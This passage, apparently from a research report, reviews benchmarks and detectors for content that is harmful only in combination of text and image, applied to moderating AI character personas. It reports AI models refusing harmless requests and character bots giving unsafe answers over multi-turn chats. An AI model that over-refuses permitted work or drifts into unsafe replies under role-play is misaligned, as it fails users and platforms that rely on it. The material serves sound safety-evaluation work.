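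The newer models did better on the simpler question of whether a pair was unsafe. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both reached an F1 score of 74.6 out of 100, compared with 54.1 for GPT-4o. Human annotators scored 91, although each annotator's own rating counted toward the majority vote that set the correct answer.

GPT-4o's score is worse than it sounds, since about a third of the pairs are unsafe, so a program that flagged every pair would score 49. GPT-4o caught 93% of the 400 harmful pairs in MSTS, an earlier test. MSTS had no harmless pairs, so it couldn't measure how many of those the model would flag.

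### Describing both parts without connecting them

MuPHI, a test by Saha and colleagues, contains 659 harmful and 971 harmless memes. The researchers generated the pictures with AI and then added captions. The harmless memes use the same kinds of pictures as the harmful ones, but with different captions. For example, a picture of a person eating with chopsticks appears once with the caption "strange food tastes", which mocks East Asian food, and once with "lunch break".

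Two annotators reviewed every meme in MuPHI and marked for revision any that were ambiguous or depended on a particular culture. MuPHI is therefore closer to Mia's case than to Doormat's, which only people who know the boy would understand.

Saha and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and six open-weight models on 96 of the memes, half of them harmful. They supplied each caption as text along with the picture, so a model that misread the lettering would still have the right words.

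| | Harmful memes caught | Harmless memes passed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 90% | 81.1 |
| Six open-weight models | 88–98% | 15–48% | 45.9–67.3 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding harmful items and one for finding harmless items. GPT-5.5 flagged 40 memes, and 35 of them were harmful, so its precision was 87.5%. Its recall was 35 of 48, or 72.9%. The F1 score combines the two:

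> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.875 × 0.729 / (0.875 + 0.729) ≈ 0.80

The same calculation for the harmless memes gives about 0.83, and the average of the two scores is 0.81. A model that flagged all 96 memes would have an F1 of 0.67 for the harmful ones but zero for the harmless ones, so its macro-F1 would be 0.33.

The open-weight models caught more harmful memes than GPT-5.5, but they also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged only 5 of the 48 harmless memes but missed 13 of the 48 harmful ones. If these results carried over to personas, a platform that used one of the open-weight models with this prompt would block many acceptable personas. The rates are rough because the test included so few memes.

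The open-weight models' explanations suggest that they could identify what was in the picture. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, graded the explanations by comparing them with ones that people had checked and corrected. At least 87.5% got good marks for describing the picture, and at least 87.5% for describing the caption. Only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and the prompt, got good marks for identifying why the combination was harmful.

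Asking these models to write separate descriptions before giving a verdict raised their average macro-F1 from 53 to 71, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 48 to 76. GPT-5.5 declined slightly because it corrected two mistakes but made five new ones, all of them missed harm. In one case it described the sexual meaning of the text and image together, but defined harm so narrowly that it passed the meme.

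Palaskar and colleagues got a similar result on VLSU. Asking the models to analyze the image, the text and then the two together raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 46 to 54 but left Gemini 2.5's at about 65. Step-by-step instructions seem to help weaker models most, so a platform should test them on the model it plans to use.

### When the picture is replaced by words

Giving a model the same information in words can also show whether pictures cause the difficulty. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini to combine each picture and question into one sentence, then compared how models responded to the sentence and to the original pair.

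Twelve of the 13 models in this comparison responded safely less often to the image-text pairs than to the sentences Gemini wrote from them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, responded safely to 55% of the pairs and 63% of the sentences. Gemini had to understand each pair to write its sentence, so it may have spelled out connections that the other models would have missed. This could explain part of the difference.

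This suggests a simple joint check in which one model describes the avatar and another reads the description with the rest of the profile. The evidence is mixed. When Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures with captions in 200 VLSBench pairs, Qwen2-VL's rate of safe responses rose from 16% to 22.5%, but InternVL2.5's fell from 17% to 11.5%. A caption can also leave out an important detail, such as whether "a girl in a raincoat" is a child or a young woman.

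Text can also lead a model to misjudge a picture it would otherwise get right. Liu and colleagues asked models whether two objects of different colours had the same shape, after telling them that a change of colour often means a change of shape. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 62% of ordinary questions about the pictures, but only 45% of those with such misleading information.

Mia's description might have a similar effect, because it gives her age as 23. A model that overweights the written age could approve her even if it would have identified a child from the drawing alone. Liu and colleagues did not test false ages, so this is a guess, but a platform could check it by asking the model for the figure's apparent age before sending the text.

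Palaskar and colleagues also concluded that models rely too much on text, because the models' verdicts on a pair matched their verdicts on the text more often than those on the photograph. Some of this reliance is correct on VLSU, where an unsafe text always makes the pair unsafe but an unsafe photograph can be part of a legitimate history question.

### Changing one part to see if the verdict changes

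A counterfactual test uses pairs of items that differ only in the text or the image, like the memes and benign confounders in Hateful Memes. If the change makes a harmful item harmless, a model that combines text and image correctly should change its verdict too. Saha and colleagues used 457 pairs of memes from MuPHI in which only the caption changes, and 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes in which only the picture changes. In one Hateful Memes pair, a caption about a truck that comes with a dishwasher is a harmless joke with one picture, but with the other it insults a woman by comparing her to an appliance.

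They counted how often the model's verdict changed between the two memes and how often it judged both correctly. The second count is necessary because a model can change its verdict in the wrong direction, allowing the harmful meme and flagging the harmless one.

In almost every setting, the model gave the two memes in a pair different verdicts less than half the time. The highest share of pairs with both memes judged correctly was 35% on MuPHI and 25% on Hateful Memes. A model that flagged everything would score zero on this measure, as it would on the paired questions in PolicyShiftBench.

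The 35% is lower than the other MuPHI results would suggest. With separate descriptions, the best open-weight model got about three-quarters of the 96 test memes right. Even if each of its mistakes had been in a different pair, it would have got both memes right in about half of the pairs. The 457 pairs were probably harder than the test memes, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing.

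A platform could make its own counterfactual test from personas. A joint check should flag Mia, but pass the version where a woman in a summer dress replaces the girl in the picture and the version where a children's mystery replaces the romance in the text. If the check flags all three, it may be reacting only to the words "your new girlfriend" or to any picture of a child. A few hundred such sets of three would show this more clearly than a large collection of ordinary profiles.

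### Moderation services compared with general models

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared moderation services with general models on the same task. The test has 287 harmful sets of pictures and 287 harmless ones, with no text. Each picture looks harmless on its own, but the pictures in a harmful set suggest harm when seen together. For example, scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down together suggest an overdose.

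The services accept only one image at a time, so the researchers merged each set into a single picture. They tested the general models on both the merged pictures and the separate images.

| System | Merged: harmful sets caught | Merged: harmless sets flagged | Separate: harmful sets caught | Separate: harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 10% | 5% | n/a | n/a |
| OpenAI moderation | 16% | 3% | n/a | n/a |
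| Baidu | 22% | 3% | n/a | n/a |
| Tencent | 30% | 17% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 10% | 76% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 10% | 86% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 9% | 94% | 33% |

When the pictures in each set were merged into one, GPT-5.4 caught two to six times as many harmful sets as the services. Merging makes the comparison fairer, because the general models had an advantage when they received the pictures separately. The services' low scores are unsurprising, since a picture of an empty medicine bottle fits none of the usual categories, such as violence or nudity.

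All three general models missed more harm when the pictures were merged. Gemini and Claude also made fewer wrong flags, so merging may mainly have made them less likely to flag anything. GPT-5.4 made more wrong flags. A platform that sends a model a screenshot of a whole profile might lose accuracy in a similar way, though a screenshot with text is different from several photographs side by side. Sending the avatar and the text fields separately seems safer until someone has compared the two methods.

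Claude caught the most harm, but it also flagged a third of the harmless sets. GPT-5.4 missed the danger in a sequence with a railway line, an approaching train and a lone figure. It also mistook a hobbyist's sale for an illegal deal when shown pictures of collectibles, cash and handwritten notes. Fantasy characters often come with daggers, potions and mysterious packages, so false alarms like this could be common on a character platform.

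The test probably overstates the general models' performance slightly. Lv and colleagues used the same three models to label sets automatically when all three agreed, and human annotators labeled the rest. The models would tend to do well on sets they had helped label. Most of the harmful sets also came from image generators, using a method that split a dangerous scene into harmless pieces, and real users may combine pictures less neatly.

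### How instructions shift the balance of mistakes

The wording of a prompt can change a model's mistakes much as moving the threshold changes a classifier's. Palaskar and colleagues gave two models the VLSU pairs with one instruction that stressed avoiding harm and another that stressed helpfulness, and counted how often each model refused to answer.

| Model and emphasis | Safe pairs refused | Borderline pairs refused | Unsafe pairs refused |
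|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, avoiding harm | 35% | 62% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5, being helpful | 5% | 10% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, avoiding harm | 13% | 23% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, being helpful | 23% | 31% | 58% |

The helpful wording removed most of Gemini's unnecessary refusals, but the model then answered nearly half of the unsafe requests. Qwen got worse on all three kinds of pair, so a platform can't assume that a gentler prompt will at least reduce wrong flags. Both models are old, and refusing to answer a question differs from rejecting a profile. But a moderation prompt is also an instruction, so a small change to it could change the error rates even if no one chose a new threshold.

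Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between models. They measured how often each model responded safely to harmful text-image pairs, and how often it answered normally when a harmless pair contained alarming words or images. Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 70% of the harmful pairs, the highest share of the 16 models, but it answered only 63% of the harmless ones normally. Ovis2.5-9B, another small open-weight model, answered 90% of the harmless pairs normally but responded safely to only 36% of the harmful ones.

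Gemini 3 Pro did fairly well on both, with 67% and 93%. It also answered 93% of the harmless questions about games and fictional worlds, compared with 58% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A better model can therefore reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other by as much, and the difference on fiction matters especially for a site full of invented characters. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these tests, already has successors, which may have improved further.

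Platforms can also ask a more specific question than the researchers did. In the simpler VLSU question, researchers asked models whether content was "unsafe, harmful, or malicious", and in MuPHI they asked models to judge it harmful or benign. A platform could ask about the persona's romantic role and the figure's apparent age, the same two facts that separate checks could report. That would tell the model what to connect, which the open-weight models often failed to do on MuPHI.

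This should make Mia easier to detect than a typical item in these tests, but their results don't show how often models would detect her. None of VLSU's 15 harm categories covers sexualising minors, and even a model that connects the two facts perfectly would still have to judge the age of a drawn figure.

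## Detectors trained to read text and image together

The open-weight models tested on MuPHI could usually describe a meme's picture and caption, but they often failed to identify why the two were harmful together. Developers can target that step by training an existing vision-language model further on labelled examples, which changes its verdicts but not the inputs it accepts.

### Rewarding the connection

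Saha and colleagues, who built MuPHI, also developed a training method called Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning, or CHIL. The model first practises giving a bare verdict, harmful or benign. It then writes eight longer answers about each meme. Every answer has to describe the picture and caption, explain what the caption implies beside that picture, and end with a verdict. An answer that leaves out one of these parts scores −1. The rest receive this reward:

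> R = R_out + 0.4 × c × R_res

R_out is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. R_res grades the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. A small language model gives three marks out of 3, and R_res is their sum divided by nine. The marks are for:

- connecting a specific thing in the picture to specific words in the caption
- basing each step on evidence that the answer has already described
- reaching a verdict that follows from the reasoning.

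The factor c is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0.25 if it is wrong, so good reasoning can't make up for a wrong verdict.

Suppose the model receives Mia's profile. One answer points out the childlike figure and the word "girlfriend", explains that the persona presents a child as a romantic partner, and calls it harmful. With full marks, it scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. Another answer gives the same verdict because "the content seems inappropriate" and gets only three of the nine marks, so it scores about 1.13. A well-written answer that calls Mia benign scores −0.9 at best. Training makes answers that score above the average of their group of eight more likely.

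The grading model never receives the picture, so an answer that described Mia as "a young woman in a raincoat" could still get full marks for its reasoning and lose marks only for the wrong verdict.

Saha and colleagues trained three open-weight models on each of four meme datasets, comparing CHIL with training on the labels alone, and tested them on the other three datasets. When the training dataset was not Hateful Memes, CHIL did better in all 27 comparisons on unseen data, by an average of 2.5 macro-F1 points. Training on Hateful Memes with CHIL raised scores on that dataset by 8.9 points but lowered them in seven of the nine comparisons on other datasets. Across all 36 comparisons, the average gain on unseen data is less than one point. Saha and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes caused the lower scores.

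The marks for reasoning may not explain the 2.5 points either. In a separate comparison of models trained on MuPHI with and without those marks, adding them changed scores on unseen datasets by −1.1, +0.1 and −1.5 points, which is within the usual variation between training runs. Most of the benefit on new data therefore seems to come from rewarding correct verdicts.

The marks did improve the explanations, which could help a moderator review a flag. They also made a large difference on one training dataset, the COVID memes in Harm-C, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77 with the marks and 55 without them.

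CHIL helped less with pairs of memes that differ only in the caption. With CHIL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified both memes correctly in 25% of MuPHI's test pairs, compared with 21% when trained on labels alone. InternVL3-8B scored about 60% with either method.

### Learning from three sentences

Lv and colleagues trained the detector MiShield on sets of pictures that look harmless individually but suggest harm together. Comparing a persona's text with its image requires a similar kind of connection, but MiShield doesn't do this, so its results are only indirect evidence about personas.

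A stronger model prepared MiShield's training data. It listed three to five people, objects or actions in each picture, worked out how they were related, and drew a conclusion about the whole set. It then shortened this analysis to three sentences. For the overdose pictures, the first sentence might name the pills, the bottle and the man, the second might link the empty bottle to the man's condition, and the third might state the overall danger. MiShield learned to write sentences like these, followed by a verdict.

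Training on 2,294 sets, half of them harmful, made a large difference on the team's own test:

| | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 45% | 4% | 70.6% |
| MiShield-8B, trained from it | 92% | 10% | 91.1% |

MiShield caught twice as many harmful sets, but it also flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. Its accuracy was still higher than GPT-5.4's 84.7%.

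MiShield's lead was much smaller on one outside dataset and disappeared on another. It scored 77.9% on UnsafeBench, 1.5 points above the best general model, and 83.3% on LlavaGuard, half a point below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both datasets consist of single images, so the results show that MiShield can still judge ordinary pictures, but they don't test whether it can make connections in new kinds of material.

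It is also unclear how much the three sentences contribute. Lv and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from the training examples and reported that accuracy fell from 91.1% to between 88.0% and 90.4%. They describe this as an experiment on a smaller, 4B model, but 91.1% is the 8B model's score. Elsewhere in the paper, the 4B model with all three sentences scored 87.6%, lower than any of the shortened versions. No version removed all three sentences, so the experiment can't show whether labels alone would have worked as well.

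In Saha and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78 on MuPHI when trained to reproduce written explanations along with the labels, compared with 90 when trained on labels alone. For the machine producing hundred-dollar bills, the version trained on explanations wrote a fluent explanation about "financial empowerment" and gave a benign verdict. The training explanations averaged 115 words. MiShield's are shorter and may leave less room for such padding, but nobody has compared the two directly.

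### Following associations

The toxicity association graphs of Wu and colleagues involve no training. A general model lists concepts from the image and the text, and these form two trees, each with up to four layers. Two concepts might be linked because they look alike, have the same use, or often occur in the same place. The model gives each link a probability, and the probabilities of all the links from one concept add up to 1.

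The system searches for a harmful pair of ideas from the top of the trees down. If it finds one, it calculates how well hidden the harm was:

> covertness = 1 − (probability of the image path × probability of the text path)

In the example of the metal flange, the score was 0.993. The paths below show how such a score could arise, with invented middle steps and probabilities:

- Image: flange → machined part (0.35) → weapon component (0.20). The path has a probability of 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07.
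- Text: items with an undefined function → unlabelled parts (0.50) → sale of weapon parts (0.20). The path has a probability of 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10.

The two paths together have a probability of 0.007, so the covertness is 1 − 0.007 = 0.993. Mia would probably score much lower, because "child" is easy to infer from the drawing and "romantic partner" is easy to infer from "your new girlfriend". The system would be unlikely to find any path from Doormat's portrait to a particular school.

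The system sets the covertness to 1 when it finds no harmful pair, so a harmless persona scores higher than the flange. Because a high score does not mean that a persona is probably harmful, a platform would have to use the separate verdict to decide what to block.

The fourth layer helps detect well-hidden harm. Gemma 3 caught 81% of the best-hidden examples in Wu and colleagues' dataset with four layers, but only 37% with three and 4% with two. The extra false positives can outweigh these gains. When the researchers added harmless examples to both datasets, the graphs lowered accuracy on Hateful Memes from 65% to 54% but raised it on their own dataset from 42% to 55%.

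Wu and colleagues defend the extra false positives by citing the F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision. The graphs raised F2 on all three mixed datasets, to between 0.61 and 0.76. But if half the examples in a dataset are harmful, a detector that flags everything gets an F2 of 0.83, so a detector can score high and still wrongly flag many harmless examples.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Building both trees takes about 38 calls to the model. Each tree can hold about 24 ideas, so there are up to 24 × 24 = 576 pairs to check, although the system can put several pairs into one call. It can stop as soon as it finds a harmful pair, so harmless personas, which are nearly all of them, need the most calls.

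### Guard models from 2026

A platform may prefer a ready-made guard model to training its own. Recent ones differ in what they accept and in what they return.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for text, images, video and audio. It writes out its reasoning, then judges both the user's request and the assistant's reply. During training, correct answers earned less reward if they exceeded 250 tokens. This cut the average answer from about 280 tokens to 177 without lowering the F1 scores. Shorter answers take less time and money to generate.

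Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used far more data and no written reasoning in *SafeAtlas-VL*. Their SafeAtlas Guard places content on one of five levels from safe to unsafe and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. A platform could publish content with low scores, block content with high scores and send the rest to moderators. It shouldn't rely on small differences in score, though, because human judges agreed with the order of two items only 34% of the time when the scores differed by less than 5, compared with 97% when they differed by at least 50.

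*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes JudiAct, a guard that receives the rules it has to apply and chooses one of four actions: allow, warn, review or refuse. Before deciding, it writes three short notes on the facts, any condition that needs checking, and how the rules apply.

| Guard | Sizes | Training examples | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 3B and 7B | 181,000 | Reasoning, then harmful or unharmful |
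| SafeAtlas Guard | 2B, 4B and 8B | 1.5 million | One of five levels, a category and a risk score |
| JudiAct | 4B | 20,126, plus 59,748 from related tasks | Three notes, then one of four actions |

All three were built to check conversations with an assistant. A persona's profile is not a request or a reply, so a platform would have to adapt the prompt and test whether the guard still works.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score of 77.9 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B, an earlier guard, on the VLGuard test, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues report 89.8. Zhu and colleagues list VLGuard as an image-only test, so the two teams may have given the guard different inputs.

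GuardReasoner-Omni's best result also provides little evidence about how often it flags harmless content. Its 7B version scored 99.6 on SPA-VL, a set of images paired with requests. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, every request in SPA-VL is harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. SPA-VL was also one of the sources of GuardReasoner-Omni's training data. Its score of 92.6 on HoliSafe, another image-text set, is more informative because HoliSafe isn't among the listed training sources. The earlier guard scored 74.4 on HoliSafe.

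Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested several guards under the same setup. The table gives each guard's F1 score for detecting unsafe content in 2,000 image-request pairs from their own benchmark, and its average F1 score over seven outside tests of images, requests and replies.

| Guard | Image-request pairs | Average of seven outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 95.4 | 79.7 |
| SafeAtlas Guard-2B | 95.5 | 79.1 |
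| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 86.1 | 73.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety-4B | 84.5 | 69.8 |
| ProGuard-7B | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 61.1 | 45.1 |

The 2B model did almost as well as the 8B one, which helps a platform that has to check millions of personas. The first column favours SafeAtlas Guard because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels. In the second column, the team could set SafeAtlas Guard's threshold for each test using separate examples from that test, where these were available. The other guards mostly gave a plain yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust.

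The labels come from three older guard models, one of which reads only text. Each model classified every request and reply, and the five label levels reflect how far the models agreed. If all three missed a harmful combination of text and image, SafeAtlas Guard was trained to treat it as safe. Human reviewers checked 4,500 examples and found 94.3% of them correctly labeled, but these examples covered all kinds of harm, not just harmful combinations.

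*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general models with eight guards, including both sizes of GuardReasoner-Omni, which a different team built. Large enough general models did well without special training, but the guards still had trouble detecting harmful intent hidden across text and images.

The team also replaced pictures, text, audio and video with harmless blank versions, and some guards still flagged them. In another test, the team paired harmless pictures with wording common in attempts to trick models, and guards often reacted to the wording. A platform could run a similar check by replacing Mia's avatar with a blank square. If the guard still flags her, it is reacting to the romance alone rather than to its combination with the avatar.

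He and colleagues went further and built groups of four by pairing each of two pictures with each of two requests. In one group, the first picture shows a damaged lifting sling, and the second shows a part of the sling with no visible damage. Using the damaged sling to lift a load is dangerous, but showing it in a lesson without a load is not. Mia and the three personas made from similar parts form the same kind of group, since only the combination of the girl's picture and the romance text is harmful.

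JudiAct reached a macro-F1 of 52.7 when judging the risk of an image and request together, compared with 6.0 for the model it was trained from. The original model scored so low that some of the gain probably comes from learning to use the team's labels. JudiAct's score is also well short of perfect, even though the test cases were built the same way as the training data.

### The habits of a dataset

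A detector can do well on a test by learning patterns specific to one dataset. In real meme collections, the same politicians, events and jokes often appear in both the training and test examples. A model may learn to label memes as harmful because they show a certain politician's face, regardless of what each meme means.

Saha and colleagues looked for this problem by testing detectors on datasets they had not been trained on. The table shows the results for detectors trained on Harm-C, the COVID meme dataset. Harm-P contains political memes, and guessing would score about 50.

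| Detector trained on Harm-C | Harm-C | Hateful Memes | Harm-P | MuPHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCap (2023) | 80.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 41.4 |
| RGCL (2024) | 76.2 | 46.3 | 61.1 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labels only | 74.2 | 63.5 | 49.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHIL | 77.0 | 64.2 | 51.6 | 76.2 |

ProCap had the best score on the COVID memes but did about as well as guessing on the others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did much better than ProCap on Hateful Memes and MuPHI, even with ordinary training on labels. CHIL added another 0.5 to 2.2 points on the unseen datasets. These results suggest that choosing a better base model helps more than changing the reward. On Harm-P, however, both versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B did little better than guessing.

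Part of the drop occurs because the datasets define harm differently. A meme that encourages counterfeiting is harmful in MuPHI but wouldn't count as hateful in Hateful Memes. Even a detector that had learned one definition perfectly would score lower under another. Character platforms' rules also differ, for example on personas who appear to be minors. A guard that is given the rules, as JudiAct is, may handle these differences better than one with a fixed definition.

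### Generated examples and real creators

Researchers generate much of their training data because harmful combinations are rare and hard to collect. Generation also lets them change the text or the image while keeping the other the same, as in MuPHI. Training on generated data can work well. When Saha and colleagues trained a model on MuPHI alone, it averaged 63.2 on two unseen sets of real memes. When they replaced some of the MuPHI examples with real memes from Hateful Memes, the average was 63.0, so the real memes did not improve the result.

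But generated examples can contain cues that reveal the correct label. For MuPHI's harmless memes, a model wrote short positive phrases to suit each picture. A detector could learn that cheerful captions are harmless and get many answers right without using the picture. This might explain part of the 97 that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached on MuPHI after CHIL training. Scoring a detector that reads only the captions would be an easy way to test this.

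MiShield's data may have a similar problem, because image generators produced most of its harmful sets. If more of the harmless sets were ordinary photographs, a detector could gain accuracy by recognising generated pictures. Recognising them would be useless on a platform where most creators generate their avatars.

Real creators also write differently from the models that generate these examples. Wu and colleagues' dataset includes a caption about a person who "meticulously logs graffiti removal needs" during a building inspection. Someone making an abusive persona is more likely to write a few words, borrow slang or drop a letter from a name. Creators can also adapt after a rejection, which a fixed dataset doesn't capture.

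The training data may lack some of the most important cases. Before building SafeAtlas-VL, Wang, Zhu and colleagues removed pictures that their filters flagged as showing minors or identifiable faces. This protects people's privacy, but Mia's avatar looks like a child and Doormat's is a portrait of a real pupil. The guard would have had few profiles like theirs to learn from, even if it was trained on all 1.5 million remaining examples.

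## Checking a whole persona, and the cost of wrong flags

Even a guard trained on thousands of profiles like Mia's could assess only the parts it received. A joint check of the name and avatar leaves out the hidden definition, anything the creator changes after approval, and everything the persona says in chats.

### What the persona goes on to say

Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI. They presented the results in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. On each platform, they chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 others. They divided 5,000 questions from a public safety test among the characters in each group, and a judging model rated the answers.

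The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose language models. The safest platform, LoveScape, had a rate of nearly 39%, higher than any of the general-purpose models. The questions came from a deliberately difficult part of the test, so ordinary users should get unsafe answers less often. The general-purpose models also had no character to play, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the platforms' models from that of the creators' instructions.

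Characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content still gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions in that category. This is a problem for rules that depend on a persona's rating, like IsekaiZero's, because a persona with the right rating can still produce content in chat that the rating doesn't allow.

Wei and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which characters would give unsafe answers most often, and it reached an F1 score of 0.81. They counted a character as unsafe if its share of unsafe answers was more than one standard deviation above the average and as safe if the share was below the average, and they left out the characters in between. A platform would have to classify those characters too, so its task would be harder. The classifier was less reliable for particular kinds of harm, with F1 scores of about 0.7 for seven of the 16 categories and below 0.67 for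 the rest.

The classifier's inputs included each character's popularity, age, occupation, personality and relationship to the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred most of these from the tags, description and opening scene, without the avatar. The score therefore doesn't measure what images would add, and Mia's age would be input as young adult.

Correcting her age might even make the prediction worse. Child characters gave fewer unsafe answers than their platform's average, so a classifier that learned this pattern could treat a childlike avatar as a sign of safety. The classifier predicts how a character will answer dangerous questions, and deciding whether a platform should publish the profile is a different problem.

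Asking a persona a few test questions before publication would miss many failures. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) created 1,300 combinations of an invented user, a companion and a situation. One model played the user and steered the conversation towards a particular harm, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. The model playing the companion received only its character card and the conversation so far.

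Across ten companion models, 9.8% of conversations became unsafe when the companion replied once, and 28.1% when it replied seven times. Of the seven-reply conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so in the first reply, and 44% after the third. At seven replies, the unsafe rate was 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% for Qwen3-32B. The simulated users were pushing for a bad reply, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary chats become unsafe.

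Chai's replayed conversations may also miss this kind of drift, because the earlier replies in a logged chat came from other personas.

Liao and colleagues used the failures to train CompanionGuard, which reads a conversation and judges the latest reply. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe replies was 77.5, only slightly above the 76.2 that a guard would get by flagging every example, because 528 of the 857 test examples were unsafe. Its accuracy, which is more informative, was 73.5%. Together, the F1 score and accuracy imply that CompanionGuard caught 390 of the 528 unsafe replies (74%) and wrongly flagged 89 of the 329 safe ones (27%).

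By the same calculation, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the unsafe replies but flagged 73% of the safe ones. Each safe example came from a conversation that turned unsafe in the next reply, so both systems would probably wrongly flag fewer replies in ordinary chats. CompanionGuard's clearest advantage was naming the type of harm, which could help a moderator decide what to do.

Some harm also depends on who is chatting. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika, an app built around a single companion, with simulated users who had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder. They judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful, but the share rose to 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about ways to compensate for eating. A platform can't foresee every such user when it checks a persona at publication,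 so it needs to monitor conversations as well as profiles.

### One persona through a full check

The following design combines parts that researchers have published separately. Nobody has tested how well the parts work together.

Suppose Mia's creator submits her as "M1a". The platform first normalises the name to "Mia", then compares both spellings with its list of protected names. Neither matches, so the name isn't flagged. This check would matter more for "Jeffrey Epsten", if it also allowed for a missing letter.

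Next, the platform collects signs of identity, age and role from every field, including the hidden definition. Wei and colleagues offer some evidence that a language model can do this for text. Gemini's labels matched the majority vote of three models 91.2% of the time, although Gemini's own vote counted towards that majority. The researchers also checked 100 characters themselves and agreed with the labels for 96.

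A vision-language model estimates the figure's age without receiving the text, so that the written age can't influence it. OCR reads any words in the picture. For Mia, the results might look like this:

| Part | What the platform records |
|---|---|
| Name | "Mia", no known person |
| Tagline | Romantic partner |
| Description | Aged 23, works in a bookshop |
| Greeting | Mildly flirtatious |
| Definition | Affectionate towards the user, no age |
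| Avatar | Drawing, looks about nine, no writing |

This step is harder when a persona contains more than one character. Kieserman and colleagues found that many creators put a whole family or classroom into one persona. One character might be a child and another an adult in a romance, so the platform has to record age and romance separately for each character.

The platform then compares the results using a short list of rules. A useful rule would select any romantic character with a sign of being under 18 in any field, which includes Mia because of her avatar. The platform shouldn't send every mismatch onwards, because some are allowed, such as a 1,000-year-old who looks 20.

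A joint model now receives Mia's original text, her avatar and the platform's written rule, for example that nobody who looks under 18 may be a romantic partner, whatever age the text gives. The platform can also ask the model to justify its answer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had vision-language models follow each decision, including decisions to allow content, with a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. Software can check that the quotations appear in the policy. But the model gives its reasons after deciding, so they may not be what led to the decision.

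If the joint model flags Mia, a moderator looks at the whole profile and makes the final decision. The moderator can reject her or ask the creator for a different avatar. If the creator supplies a picture of an adult woman, Mia becomes an ordinary romance character.

The platform has to repeat the comparison after every edit. Otherwise, the creator could get Mia approved with the adult picture and then switch to the girl in the raincoat. The platform can save money by analysing only the new picture, but it has to compare the result with all the existing fields. It should also run the check when a private persona becomes public and when the platform changes its rules.

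Before publication, the platform could hold several conversations of at least seven turns with the persona, but it would still need to monitor later chats. It would also still need user reports, as Doormat shows. A rule that selects any realistic portrait of an unknown person combined with instructions to humiliate the character would catch the original version, but the version with a cartoon of Tom's red curls would pass every step until someone at the school reported it.

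### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose creators submit 100,000 new personas, of which 500 are harmful only because of how their parts combine and the other 99,500 are acceptable. No error rates have been published for checking a persona's parts together, so this calculation uses rates from the test of picture sets by Lv and colleagues. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 75.6% and a false positive rate of about 6.3% when it received the pictures separately. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 94.1% and about 32.7%.

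Applied to every new persona, GPT-5.4's rates give:

> Harmful personas caught: 0.756 × 500 ≈ 378
>
> Acceptable personas flagged: 0.0627 × 99,500 ≈ 6,200
>
> Precision: 378 / (378 + 6,200) ≈ 6%

| Borrowed rates | Harmful personas caught | Acceptable personas flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 378 | about 6,200 | about 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 470 | about 32,600 | about 1.4% |

At Claude's rates, the check catches 92 more harmful personas but also makes more than 26,000 extra wrong flags. GPT-5.4's 92% precision on the original test depended on half of the picture sets being harmful, and it would be lower in this example, where only one persona in 200 is harmful.

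The result depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful personas. With 50 instead of 500, GPT-5.4's precision would fall to about 0.6%. With 5,000, it would rise to about 39%. The true number is unknown and probably differs between platforms. The rates taken from the test are also uncertain, because the test used sets of pictures without text, and both models have successors.

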